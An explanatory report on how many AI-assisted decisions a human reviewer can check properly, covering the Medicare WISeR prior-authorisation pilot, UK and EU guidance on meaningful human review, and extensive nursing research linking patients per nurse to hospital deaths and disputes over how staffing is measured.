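# Reviewer caseload limits and the quality of human oversight of AI decisions

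## What reviewing AI decisions involves and why workload matters

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors or checks an AI system's outputs and has the power to change or stop them. Insurers, hospitals, banks, employers and government agencies rely on it when software helps decide who gets treatment, credit, a job or a benefit. Checking takes staff time, and organizations often buy the software to save staff time. Few rules limit how many outputs one person may check in a day, and nobody has settled how many a person can check before starting to miss wrong ones. Hospitals have faced a similar problem with nurses for decades, which has led to extensive research, some laws and formal procedures for objecting to an unsafe workload.

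Clinicians do this kind of checking in WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some younger people with disabilities. The pilot began in six states in January 2026. Before a patient gets certain treatments, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set out the rules in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025).

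Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. The doctor sends a request and the medical records to the company that covers Ohio, which checks the request against Medicare's coverage rules. (A doctor may skip this step, but then the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.) The software may approve the request without human involvement, but a clinician with expertise in that kind of treatment must review every refusal. CMS (2025) put this more strongly when it announced the pilot, promising that refusals would come from "licensed clinicians, not machines".

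If the clinician agrees that Medicare should not pay, the company notifies the doctor, the patient and the regional contractor that handles Medicare's bills. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and can ask to discuss it with a clinician. The doctor can also give the injection anyway and bill Medicare. If the contractor then denies the bill, the denial can be appealed through the ordinary process. For a patient who gives up after the first refusal, the clinician's review is the only human check.

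The clinician is a reviewer, a person whose job is to check individual AI outputs before or after they take effect. The software's recommended refusal is a consequential output, meaning an AI recommendation or decision that materially affects a person's health, money, liberty or rights. Rejecting the recommendation and approving the injection would be an override. The clinician's caseload is the number of cases the company assigns to them over a stated period, say 60 a day. A throughput cap would be a rule setting the maximum number they may review in that period. CMS's requirements for the companies include using clinicians with relevant expertise, but they don't include a throughput cap.

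Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS (EFF, 2026). CMS expects an answer to each request within 72 hours. Over about 60 working days, 20,000 refusals come to some 330 a day between the two companies. Ten clinicians sharing them over eight-hour days would have about 14 minutes for each, and three would have about four. EFF does not report how many clinicians did the work. The real load was probably heavier, because clinicians also spend time on cases where they override the software, and those are not counted as refusals.

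These reviewers' employers face pressure from both deadlines and the way they are paid. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that in February 2026 CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. Some were 23 days old, though Genzeon had agreed to decide within three days. The companies also earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not end in a paid claim. They lose that payment if the patient wins on appeal, but poor quality scores cut their rates by only 5 to 10 percent, according to EFF. This does not show that hurried clinicians approved wrong refusals. The companies mostly blamed the delays on a rushed launch, and Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not show that patients lost care they needed.

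### Four kinds of limit

An employer or regulator who wanted to limit a reviewer's workload could limit any of four things, and each leaves a different gap.

| What the rule limits | Example | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per day (a throughput cap) | No more than 100 cases | Rushing through all 100 before lunch |
| Time per case | At least 5 minutes on each | A 12-hour shift with 144 cases |
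| People or systems supervised at once | No more than five patients, or five AI agents | Five very demanding ones at the same time |
| Hours worked | No more than eight hours a day | Any pace at all within the eight hours |

Simple arithmetic links cases, time and hours:

average minutes per case = minutes available ÷ number of cases

A reviewer with 100 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 4.8 minutes for each, with no time for breaks, meetings or messages. If those take 90 minutes, the average falls to 3.9. A rule requiring ten minutes per case would limit the reviewer to 48 cases in eight hours, even if it set no daily maximum.

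The average time per case doesn't show how much time each case needs. Suppose 80 of the 100 cases are easy and take two minutes each. That leaves 320 minutes for the other 20, or 16 minutes each. A reviewer might reasonably divide the day this way, but a rule requiring at least 4.8 minutes on every case would prevent it, because the easy cases would take up time that the hard ones need. In nursing, the amount of care or attention a patient needs is called acuity, and a daily count of cases doesn't measure the equivalent for reviewers.

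The formula fits less well when someone supervises several things at once. A nurse with five patients looks after them all at the same time. Each patient can have an average of 12 minutes of the nurse's hour, or 7.5 minutes if there are eight patients, but the average is not much help when two of them get worse in the same ten minutes. California's legal ratios for hospital nurses limit how many patients a nurse has at one time. The US limit on how many cervical screening slides one person may examine is a daily count, which is closer to the Medicare clinician's situation.

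A caseload limit also requires enough reviewers to handle the incoming cases. If 150 cases arrive each day for a reviewer who may check only 100, 250 are waiting by the end of a five-day week. The organisation can hire more reviewers, let people wait, or let some outputs through unchecked. The harm from the last option depends on which outputs go unchecked. Innovaccer, the WISeR company for Ohio, provides an example, although its problem was software that was not ready for the launch rather than a shortage of reviewers. It told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. That may have cost Medicare money, but automatic refusals would have put the burden on patients.

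### What official texts require

Among UK and EU authorities, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closest to addressing reviewers' workload directly. In *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a "manageable caseload" and enough resources to spend appropriate time on the task. It also expects them to log each override and the reasons for it. It does not say how many cases would be manageable.

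Under a second strand of ICO guidance, a reviewer's haste can change the legal status of a decision, because UK law attaches extra safeguards to significant decisions that a machine makes without "meaningful human involvement". According to ICO's guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should look at the decision while they can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits, and take account of the data behind the decision. They should do this for every person, so spot checks are not enough. A reviewer with 100 cases a day would have 4.8 minutes for each.

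The ICO found employers falling short of this in recruitment. Most of those it spoke to believed that their managers made the decisions and the software only supported them. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers with many applications to review were unlikely to look properly at low-scoring candidates. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager is trained to review every candidate but concentrates on those the software marks green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button. This is useful evidence that the problem exists, but it does not show how many applications it takes before managers stop reviewing each one properly.

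The guidance on automated decisions is also unfinished. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice, and in November 2026 ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on the subject as forthcoming. Where the draft gives a number, it is a deadline. People can ask for a human to reconsider a solely automated decision, and ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives the organisation one month to act, plus two more if the request is complex or the person has made several. Like Medicare's 72 hours, this deadline limits how long a person waits for an answer but does not guarantee that the reviewer spends any particular amount of time on the case.

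The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its September 2025 paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, advises organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review". The paper gives no number and explains that a single figure would be awkward because some checks take longer than others. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving, for example, takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. The EDPS says that it is not offering legal interpretation.

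The same paper describes Robodebt, an Australian system that between 2016 and 2019 compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices from the differences. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under policies and performance targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS treats this mainly as a failure of intentions, since staff had the power to override the system but management's priorities discouraged it. That reading seems fair, and it means a throughput cap alone might not have prevented the failure. A reviewer whose manager wants notices issued can use the extra time to issue more of them, or spend longer on each one without checking it more carefully.

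Of the texts discussed here, only the EU's AI Act will bind companies across the whole EU. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for contrary evidence. The article's only staffing number applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing, border and asylum uses. The article does not limit how many cases each reviewer handles.

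The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" arguably includes enough time, but the article does not mention time, and it expressly preserves the organisation's freedom to arrange its own resources. These duties do not apply yet. They follow the timetable given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, starting on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices.

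### Why nursing is the comparison

An employer can't learn from these texts what "manageable" means, and has to look for evidence about workload and missed problems. Nursing has more of this evidence than almost any other job. Nurses do many things that AI reviewers never do, such as washing, lifting and comforting people, but they also watch patients who are mostly fine and have to notice in time when one is not. A reviewer similarly looks at a long run of outputs, most of them probably right, and has to notice the wrong one before it does harm.

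Researchers measure the nursing version by the rate of failure to rescue, which is the death of a patient after a complication that staff might have caught and treated. If 1,000 people have surgery, 100 develop a complication such as an infection or internal bleeding, and 10 of those 100 die, the failure-to-rescue rate is 10 percent. Because the rate includes only patients who had complications, it is more sensitive to how well staff notice and respond than a death rate among all 1,000 would be.

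The same calculation works for a reviewer. If 50 of 1,000 AI refusals are wrong and the reviewer catches 35, the 15 missed errors are only 1.5 percent of all cases but 30 percent of the cases where the reviewer was needed. The second figure is harder to calculate for AI decisions, because an organisation using AI seldom knows which outputs were wrong, while a hospital usually knows which patients had complications. The override log that the ICO asks for would include the 35 errors the reviewer caught but not the 15 that were missed.

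One standard way to report the results of workload studies is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die on a well-staffed ward and 30 of 1,000 on a busy one. The risk is 2 percent on the first ward and 3 percent on the second, or 1.5 times as high. The odds are 20/980 and 30/970, which gives an odds ratio of 1.52, close to the ratio of the risks. The two measures differ more for common events. If reviewers miss 40 percent of wrong outputs on quiet days and 60 percent on busy ones, the risk is again 1.5 times as high, but the odds ratio is 2.25, and reading that as "more than twice as likely" would overstate the effect.

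A hazard ratio compares how quickly events happen in two groups, counting at each moment only the people who have not yet had the event. A hazard ratio of 1.5 for death means that, at any given moment, surviving patients in one group are dying at 1.5 times the rate of those in the other. It suits studies that follow patients day by day as staffing changes.

The most important pattern for setting a limit is a dose-response relationship, in which the outcome changes step by step as the exposure, here workload, rises. If deaths rise with each patient added to a nurse's load, it is harder to attribute the whole difference to some hospitals being worse than others, though not impossible, since worse hospitals may also hire fewer nurses. A steady rise also makes a limit harder to set, because there is no obvious point where a safe workload becomes unsafe. Whoever writes the limit has to decide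 how much extra risk is acceptable and how much to spend to avoid it.

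## How deaths rise with patients per nurse

The best-known evidence on nursing workload comes from a comparison of 168 hospitals in Pennsylvania. In *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002), Aiken, Clarke and colleagues asked registered nurses how many patients they had looked after on their last shift, then averaged the answers for each hospital. The averages ran from about four to about eight patients per nurse. The researchers linked them to the records of 232,342 people who had general, orthopaedic or vascular surgery at those hospitals in 1998 and 1999. About 2 percent of these patients, 4,535 people, died within 30 days of admission.

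For each additional patient per nurse, the odds of death were 7 percent higher, with a margin of error from 3 to 12 percent. This estimate accounts for the patients' ages and illnesses and for some differences among the hospitals. The odds of failure to rescue were also 7 percent higher.

The number of additional deaths depends on the baseline death rate. At a death rate of 2 percent, the odds of death are 20/980, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 1.07 gives odds of 0.0218, or a death rate of 2.14 percent. At that baseline, one more patient per nurse is associated with about 1.4 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

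If the effect compounds, four more patients per nurse multiply the odds of death by 1.07 four times, or by 1.31 in total. That would raise a 2 percent death rate to 2.6 percent, or six more deaths per 1,000 patients. Aiken and colleagues estimate the difference between four and eight patients per nurse at five deaths per 1,000, with a margin of error from 2.4 to 7.6. Their estimate is lower partly because 2 percent was the death rate at the hospitals' actual staffing levels, and most of the hospitals already had five or more patients per nurse.

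Aiken and other researchers repeated the analysis in nine European countries in 2014 and got almost the same result. Sermeus (2016), in *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference*, reports a 7 percent higher likelihood of death within 30 days for each patient added to a nurse's workload. Only 1.2 percent of the European patients died, according to *The impact of nurse staffing levels and nurse's education on patient mortality*, a later study of Belgian wards, so the 7 percent increase comes to about 0.8 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. That study also cites a usual load of 10.8 patients per nurse in Belgium, well above the Pennsylvania range. The close agreement between the Pennsylvania and European results is a little surprising, given how different the workloads were.

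*The association of registered nurse staffing levels and patient outcomes* (Kane et al., 2007) pooled 28 studies. For each extra full-time nurse per patient day, the odds ratio for death was 0.84 among surgical patients, 0.91 in intensive care and 0.94 among medical patients. These ratios are below 1 because they measure the effect of adding nurses instead of patients. An extra full-time nurse per patient day is a very large change. If it means eight more hours of nursing for every patient, a ward with five patients per nurse would have to drop to fewer than two. Taking three patients away from each nurse at the Pennsylvania rate would give an odds ratio of about 0.82, which is close to the surgical figure.

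A more recent American estimate is a good deal higher. Lasater, Aiken and colleagues (2021), in *Patient outcomes and cost savings associated with hospital safe nurse staffing legislation*, studied 210,493 Medicare patients aged 65 and over at 87 hospitals in Illinois, where nurses on medical and surgical wards had between 4.2 and 7.6 patients each on average. They found an odds ratio of 1.16 per added patient, with a margin of error from 1.04 to 1.28. The table shows how much the choice between 1.07 and 1.16 matters. It assumes that 2 percent of patients die when nurses have four patients each. (The Illinois patients were older, and 5.8 percent of them died.)

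| Patients per nurse | Deaths per 1,000 patients, odds ratio 1.07 | Deaths per 1,000 patients, odds ratio 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 21.4 | 23.1 |
| 6 | 22.8 | 26.7 |
| 7 | 24.4 | 30.9 |
| 8 | 26.1 | 35.6 |

The Illinois estimate is the less reliable of the two. The raw death rate was 5.6 percent at hospitals with fewer than five patients per nurse, and 6.1 percent both at those with five to six and at those with six or more. The steady 16 percent rise appears only after statistical adjustment. The staffing figures come from an average of 16 nurses per hospital, who described their workload in the winter of 2019–20, although the patients were in hospital in 2018.

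### Better hospitals may also hire more nurses

A hospital with plenty of nurses may also have better surgeons, newer equipment or managers who care more about safety, and any of these could save lives, a problem statisticians call confounding. In Pennsylvania the raw difference was 14 percent per added patient. It fell to 9 percent when Aiken and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, and to 7 percent when they also adjusted for the hospital's size, its teaching role and whether it did open-heart surgery or major transplants. These fairly crude adjustments halved the raw difference, and better measures of the patients and hospitals might have reduced it further.

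Kane and colleagues thought that a hospital's commitment to good medical care probably explained part of the pattern. *Nurse staffing and quality of patient care*, a broader review of the evidence, describes the link between staffing and deaths as "not necessarily causal". Poor care could also cause short staffing, if nurses leave hospitals where patients do badly. Aiken and colleagues acknowledged that only studies over time could rule this out.

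Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, warn that studies of a single profession may overestimate its effect, since a hospital short of nurses may also be short of doctors and other staff.

Confounding can also hide the benefit of more nurses, because hospitals give more nurses to sicker patients. Dall'Ora, Saville and colleagues (2021), in a preprint of *Nurse staffing levels and patient outcomes*, list a study of 692 newborns in intensive care in which the babies whose nurses had the most patients had far lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.18). This is probably because the unit gave its most fragile babies the most nurses.

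The same problem can inflate a result, depending on how researchers measure staffing. In *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients at eight hospitals in Catalonia, the risk of death was 59 percent lower when a ward had more than 90 percent of the nursing hours its patients needed. That difference is too large to take at face value, because the researchers calculated the hours needed from how ill the patients were. A ward with sicker patients could therefore have lower coverage with the same number of nurses.

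Most of the early evidence shares these weaknesses. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)* describes a 2014 review of 35 studies for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for England's National Health Service. Nearly all of the studies measured staffing and outcomes at a single point in time, and most compared whole hospitals. NICE decided it had too little evidence about staffing on individual wards.

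### Following the same wards over time

Researchers can avoid differences between hospitals by studying a single hospital. Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues (2011) did this in *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality*, which covered nearly 198,000 admissions and about 177,000 eight-hour shifts across 43 units of a large American hospital. They counted a shift as understaffed if registered nurses' total hours fell at least eight hours below the hospital's target for that shift, which is roughly one nurse missing.

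The hazard of death was 2 percent higher for each understaffed shift during a patient's stay. The average patient had three such shifts, for a total increase of about 6 percent, according to UCLA Health's *Risk of hospital patient mortality increases with nurse staffing shortfalls, study finds*. The hazard was 4 percent higher for each shift with unusually many admissions, discharges and transfers, which can overload a nurse even when she has the usual number of patients.

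Needleman replied to the confounding argument that this hospital had low death rates and met its staffing targets more than 85 percent of the time, so generally poor care was an unlikely explanation. Marcelline Harris, the principal investigator, said the study was "closing the door on the controversy". Her claim was premature for a study of one hospital, but the study did answer the objection that well-staffed hospitals are just better hospitals.

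Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, studied 138,133 patients on 32 wards of a hospital in the south of England over three years. They measured staffing in nursing hours per patient day, which is the nursing hours worked on a ward divided by the number of patient days in the same period. For each of a patient's first five days, they checked whether registered nurses' hours were below that ward's own average.

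Each day of below-average nurse staffing was associated with a 3 percent higher hazard of death. A patient with five such days in a row would have a hazard about 16 percent higher than a patient with none, though the average patient had about two. Days with many admissions per nurse were associated with a 5 percent higher hazard, which fits the American finding on turnover.

*Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2024) was a much larger study, covering 626,313 admissions to 185 units run by four NHS trusts, the public bodies that run England's hospitals. Each day of low nurse staffing was associated with an 8 percent higher hazard of death. Over five such days, that compounds to 47 percent, compared with 16 percent in the earlier single-hospital study.

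It isn't clear why the figures differ so much. The earlier study had each patient's vital signs on arrival, while the larger one relied on age, diagnosis, other illnesses and the route of admission. But adjusting for how ill patients were made no visible difference to the earlier study's result. The definition of a low-staffing day may matter more. *Nurse staffing levels, missed vital signs and mortality in hospitals* (Griffiths, Ball and Bloor, 2018) uses the single hospital's data and reports an increase of 3 percent for a day below the ward's average staffing and 9 percent for a day below its planned staffing.

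In *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022) analysed a year of data from 53 wards in three English hospitals. On an average ward, one extra 12-hour shift by a registered nurse was associated with 9.6 percent lower odds of a death on the ward that day. Extra support workers and agency nurses made no detectable difference. In the four-trust study, however, filling a gap with temporary nurses cut the risk by about 4 percent, compared with about 8 percent for permanent staff.

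A recent study from Japan shows how much of the raw difference in death rates can come from how ill the patients already were. Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, studied 77,289 admissions to 82 wards. They counted a patient as understaffed if nursing hours over the stay averaged less than the ward's median for the year. Of these patients, 3.3 percent died, against 2.5 percent of the rest. But the understaffed patients were also more likely to have arrived by ambulance and to have been unconscious on arrival. When the researchers matched them with similar patients who had enough nurses, the gap shrank by more than half, to 3.1 percent against 2.8 percent.

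The remaining gap came from day shifts. Short staffing in the evening and at night made no clear difference, with death rates of 3.1 and 3.0 percent. But the study had less chance of finding an effect at night, because the two groups of patients differed by less than a quarter of an hour of nursing per day on night shifts, compared with about half an hour on day shifts. The result therefore doesn't mean that hospitals can safely cut nurses at night.

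The published version of *Nurse staffing levels and patient outcomes* (Dall'Ora, Saville and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 27 papers that followed patients or hospitals over time. The reviewers rated only three at low risk of bias and 17 at serious or critical risk. They could not combine the results into one estimate because the papers measured staffing in so many ways. Even so, they concluded that more registered nurses probably prevent deaths, and they thought the most biased studies were more likely to understate the benefit than exaggerate it. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size remains uncertain.

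### What following a ward can't fix

Comparing a ward with itself on different days rules out explanations that stay the same from day to day, such as its layout, specialty, equipment and usual kind of patient. Bad management that lasts all year cannot explain why more of a hospital's patients die after thinly staffed days.

Factors that change along with staffing are harder to rule out. Hospitals have fewer doctors at weekends, and a flu outbreak could fill beds and keep nurses at home in the same week. Griffiths and colleagues checked for both in the single-hospital study. Adding weekends to the analysis barely changed the result, and flu was slightly less common among the patients who died after low-staffed days. They also found no link between a day's staffing and how ill that day's patients were on admission. These are good checks, but they cover only what the hospital recorded.

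Managers may also try harder to fill an empty shift when a ward has several patients who look likely to get worse. This would make deaths more common on well-staffed days, so the benefit of nurses would look smaller than it is. Zaranko and colleagues think this probably affected their results and may explain why agency nurses seemed to make no difference.

One result from the four-trust data suggests a bias in the other direction. Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, found that patients stayed in hospital 69 percent longer when registered nurse staffing was below average on all of their early days. In the single-hospital data, an extra hour of registered nursing a day was associated with a stay only about a quarter of a day shorter. A modest shortage of nurses is unlikely to lengthen a stay by two-thirds, so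 the patients probably differed in some way that the model did not account for. The estimate for deaths comes from a separate model and may not have the same problem, but the length-of-stay result is a reason to treat the 8 percent figure with some caution.

These studies also can't detect a ward that is always short of nurses, because they compare each day's staffing with the ward's own average. If every nurse on a ward has nine patients all year, a day with nine counts as normal. The studies are therefore strong evidence that a day with worse staffing than usual is dangerous, but weak evidence about how many patients a nurse should usually have.

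Shekelle (2013), in *Nurse-Patient Ratios as a Patient Safety Strategy*, reviewed research up to September 2012 and found no evaluation of a hospital or government deliberately adding nurses to see whether fewer patients died. Studies of staffing laws have since come closer to testing this.

### Whether missed warning signs explain the deaths

If nurses save lives by noticing trouble, a heavy workload should do most of its harm after a complication has begun. The Pennsylvania figures allow a rough check. Aiken and colleagues estimated that going from four to eight patients per nurse would add 5.0 deaths per 1,000 surgical patients and 18.2 deaths per 1,000 patients with complications. About 232 of every 1,000 surgical patients had a complication, so the second estimate equals about 4.2 extra deaths per 1,000 surgical patients. Most of the extra deaths could therefore come from worse survival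 after complications, even if heavier workloads caused no more complications.

This fits the idea that nurses miss warning signs but doesn't prove it. A nurse may notice the problem but have no time to act, or the doctor may be slow to come. Busy hospitals may also record fewer complications, which would make their survival rate after complications look worse than it is.

Sermeus cites a finding from the European project that one nurse in four reported not having time to monitor patients properly. *Nurse understaffing associated with adverse outcomes for surgical admissions* suggests that having fewer support workers on a ward may harm patients indirectly, because registered nurses take on the support workers' tasks and then delay or skip some of their own.

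The English researchers had unusually good data for testing this because nurses at the single hospital recorded vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, electronically. Griffiths, Ball and Bloor found that each extra hour of registered nursing per patient day was associated with a 2 percent lower hazard of death, cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care, taken together. Zaranko and colleagues describe the most direct evidence, a 2020 study by Smith and others. It found that when there were fewer registered nurses, staff more often failed to respond to the sickest patients as they got worse. The number of support workers made no difference.

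That links workload to missed responses. To show that missed responses explain the deaths, researchers would have to measure how much of staffing's effect on deaths disappears once they account for missed responses. If most of it remained, nurses would be saving lives in other ways too, such as preventing infections or giving medicines on time.

Saville and colleagues also divided patients in the four-trust data by their vital signs on admission. Among those who looked less ill, each day short of registered nurses was associated with a 9 percent higher hazard of death, slightly more than for patients as a whole. They estimated that ending short staffing for this group would save 4,902 lives, compared with 141 for the most acutely ill, so a hospital that gave extra nurses only to the obviously sick would miss most of the benefit. Some of the difference arises because the less ill group is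 much larger. The researchers also suggest that people who are already very sick on arrival have less to gain from early intervention than people whose complications appear later.

### The shape of the curve

To test whether the risk jumps at a particular workload, Aiken and colleagues let the effect of an added patient vary with the number a nurse already had. They found no sign that adding a seventh or eighth patient did more harm than adding a fifth. The test was not very sensitive, because only 14 of the 168 hospitals had eight or more patients per nurse and only 20 had four or fewer.

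Griffiths and colleagues also found a nearly linear relationship between staffing and deaths in the single hospital, where each additional hour of registered nursing over the first five days was associated with a 3 percent lower hazard of death. This surprised them, because an earlier pooled analysis of North American studies had found that the benefit of extra nurses shrinks as staffing improves. English wards have fewer nurses than American ones, so the researchers suggested that the hospital may never have had enough nurses for the benefit to shrink.

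Other data also show that the benefit of more nurses does not level off at normal staffing. A Swiss study of 79,893 patients, quoted by the Massachusetts Nurses Association, linked exposure to low-staffed shifts with 10 percent higher odds of death and exposure to high-staffed shifts with 9 percent lower odds. In the four English trusts, the estimated harm of a low-staffed day grew when Griffiths and colleagues set the threshold for low staffing above the ward's average.

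Aiken's line is straight in patients per nurse, while Griffiths's is straight in nursing hours per patient. One nursing post staffed around the clock provides 24 hours of nursing a day. Going from eight patients to seven raises each patient's share from 3 hours to 3.4, and going from five to four raises it from 4.8 to 6. If each extra hour does equal good, the step from five to four helps nearly three times as much as the step from eight to seven, whereas if each extra patient does equal harm, the two steps help about equally. The lines can't both be right over the whole range, but staffing on a single ward varies so little that either will fit.

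There is some evidence of a threshold. Zaranko and colleagues compared days when wards were short of registered nurses by different amounts. The odds of a death were 4 percent higher when the shortfall was at least 4 hours, 6 percent higher at 8, 9 percent at 12, 23 percent at 16, 26 percent at 20 and 37 percent at 24. The first statistically significant increase was at 16 hours, so the researchers suggest that deaths become more likely when a ward is missing more than one nurse on a 12-hour shift.

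The numbers fit a steady climb almost as well as a step at 16 hours. The margin of error at 16 hours ran from almost no increase to a 50 percent increase, and the result at 20 hours was not statistically significant. If there were a real step at 16 hours, it would be odd for the evidence to weaken just above it.

The largest increase comes from a 2015 study of French intensive care, summarised in *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals*. The risk of death was 3.5 times as high when nurses had more than 2.5 patients each as when they had fewer than one. If the two groups were about two patients apart, the risk would have to nearly double with each added patient, a far steeper rise than any on ordinary wards. A steeper rise is plausible because intensive care patients can die within minutes if nobody reacts. But comparing only the two ends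 of a range can't show where the rise begins. The researchers used 2.5 as a category boundary, and the risk may have started rising well below it.

Incomplete staffing records can also produce a false threshold. Griffiths, Ball and Bloor found extra deaths after milder shortages, but none on days when registered nursing fell below 80 percent of the ward's average. They doubted their data on these days because managers send nurses from other wards when a ward is severely short, and the hospital's rosters did not record those moves. Some of these wards probably had more nurses than the rosters showed.

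### Why the curve does not give a limit

With an odds ratio of 1.07, the fifth patient adds 1.4 deaths per 1,000 and the eighth adds 1.7. These estimates give no reason to treat five patients as acceptable and six as too many. Aiken and colleagues supported California's plan for five or six patients per nurse over the ten that hospital groups wanted, but they wrote that their results did not show whether there was a maximum ratio that hospitals should never exceed. Too few of their hospitals came near ten patients per nurse for them to estimate deaths at that level.

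Each time a hospital cuts the number of patients per nurse by one, it saves nearly as many lives as the cut before but at a good deal more cost. A hospital that always has 60 surgical patients needs 10 nurses on duty at six patients each, 12 at five, 15 at four and 20 at three. At the Pennsylvania rate, going from six to five prevents about 15 deaths for every 10,000 patients treated and takes two more nurses on duty at all times. Going from five to four prevents about 14 and takes three more, and going from four to three prevents about 13 and takes five more.

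Saville and colleagues estimate that ending all below-average staffing at the four English trusts would have prevented 6,527 of 31,885 deaths, at a cost of about £19,000 for each life saved. That is £2,778 for each added year of life in full health, and NICE regards anything under £10,000 as exceptionally good value. The estimate assumes that the shortages caused the deaths. It also can't be converted into a ratio of patients to nurses, because it measures each ward against its own average staffing, which would rise as the shortages ended.

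The clearest jump in any of these studies is in nurses' own opinions. Lasater and colleagues asked the Illinois nurses how many patients they could safely look after. Among those with four or fewer patients on their last shift, 17 percent had more than they thought safe. The share was 58 percent among those with five patients and 67 percent among those with six or more. A nurse may well feel the difference between four patients and five before it shows up in death rates. But a bill in Illinois proposed a limit of four, and some nurses may have had that number in mind when they answered.

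## Disputes over how nursing workload is measured

Limiting workload requires a way to measure it, and nursing researchers have never agreed on one. *Identifying gaps in global evidence for nurse staffing and patient care outcomes*, a review of earlier reviews, found 29 different staffing measures in the studies those reviews covered. The most common were nursing hours per patient day, in 48 studies, and patients per nurse on a shift, in 34. The same ward can look well staffed by one measure and short-staffed by another.

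### One roster, several answers

Ward A is a hypothetical ward with 24 patients at all hours. Six registered nurses work the 12-hour day shift and four work the night shift, and all ten have patients. If a researcher asks them how many patients they had on their last shift, the six day nurses each answer four and the four night nurses each answer six, for an average of 4.8.

The payroll shows ten 12-hour shifts, or 120 hours. Dividing by 24 patients gives 5.0 nursing hours per patient day. A simple formula links the two measures:

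patients per nurse = 24 ÷ nursing hours per patient day

This again gives 4.8 for Ward A. The California Health Care Foundation (2017) reports figures that fit the same formula. Half of California's hospitals had between 3.35 and 5.10 registered nurse hours per patient day on medical and surgical wards, or between 7.2 and 4.7 patients per nurse.

A third measure is the number of full-time-equivalent nurses a ward employs per 1,000 patient days, with two half-time nurses counted as one. Ward A needs about 25 to fill its roster, allowing for holidays and sickness. It has 8,760 patient days a year, so it employs about 2.9 nurses per 1,000 patient days.

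To turn that into hours, a researcher has to assume how many hours a full-time nurse works in a year. *The impact of nurse staffing levels on nursing-sensitive patient outcomes*, which follows an official German definition, assumes 220 eight-hour days, or 1,760 hours. The formula in *Evidence of the Association between Nurse Staffing Levels*, a review of Japanese research, uses 1,800. *The association between nurse staffing and hospital outcomes in injured patients*, an American study, uses 2,040, which leaves one week a year for holidays, illness and training. Ward A's 25 nurses provide 5.0 hours per patient day under the German assumption and 5.8 under the American one.

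The remaining measures compare a ward with its own target or average. Suppose the hospital assesses that Ward A's patients need 132 hours of nursing a day, and the ward provides 114 on average. If it provides 120 hours today, it is 12 hours below its target and 6 hours above its average.

Ward B also has 24 patients, but only five nurses by day and three at night care for them. Another two by day and one at night supervise, find beds and plan discharges. The patients are less ill and need 90 hours of care a day. The nurses caring for them provide 96 hours today and 102 on an average day.

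| Measure | Ward A | Ward B | Better staffed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per nurse, from a survey of nurses with patients | 4.8 | 6.0 | A |
| Registered nurse hours per patient day, from payroll | 5.0 | 5.5 | B |
| Full-time equivalents per 1,000 patient days | 2.9 | 3.1 | B |
| Hours against the ward's target | 12 below | 6 above | B |
| Hours against the ward's own average | 6 above | 6 below | A |

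"Patients per nurse" can count all the nurses a ward employs or only those on duty at one time. Japan's payment rules used the first count before 2006 and have used the second since then. *Expansion of discharge planning system in Japan* gives the example of a ward with 40 patients and 20 nurses, of whom at most four can be on duty together. That ward has two patients per nurse under the old rule and ten under the new one.

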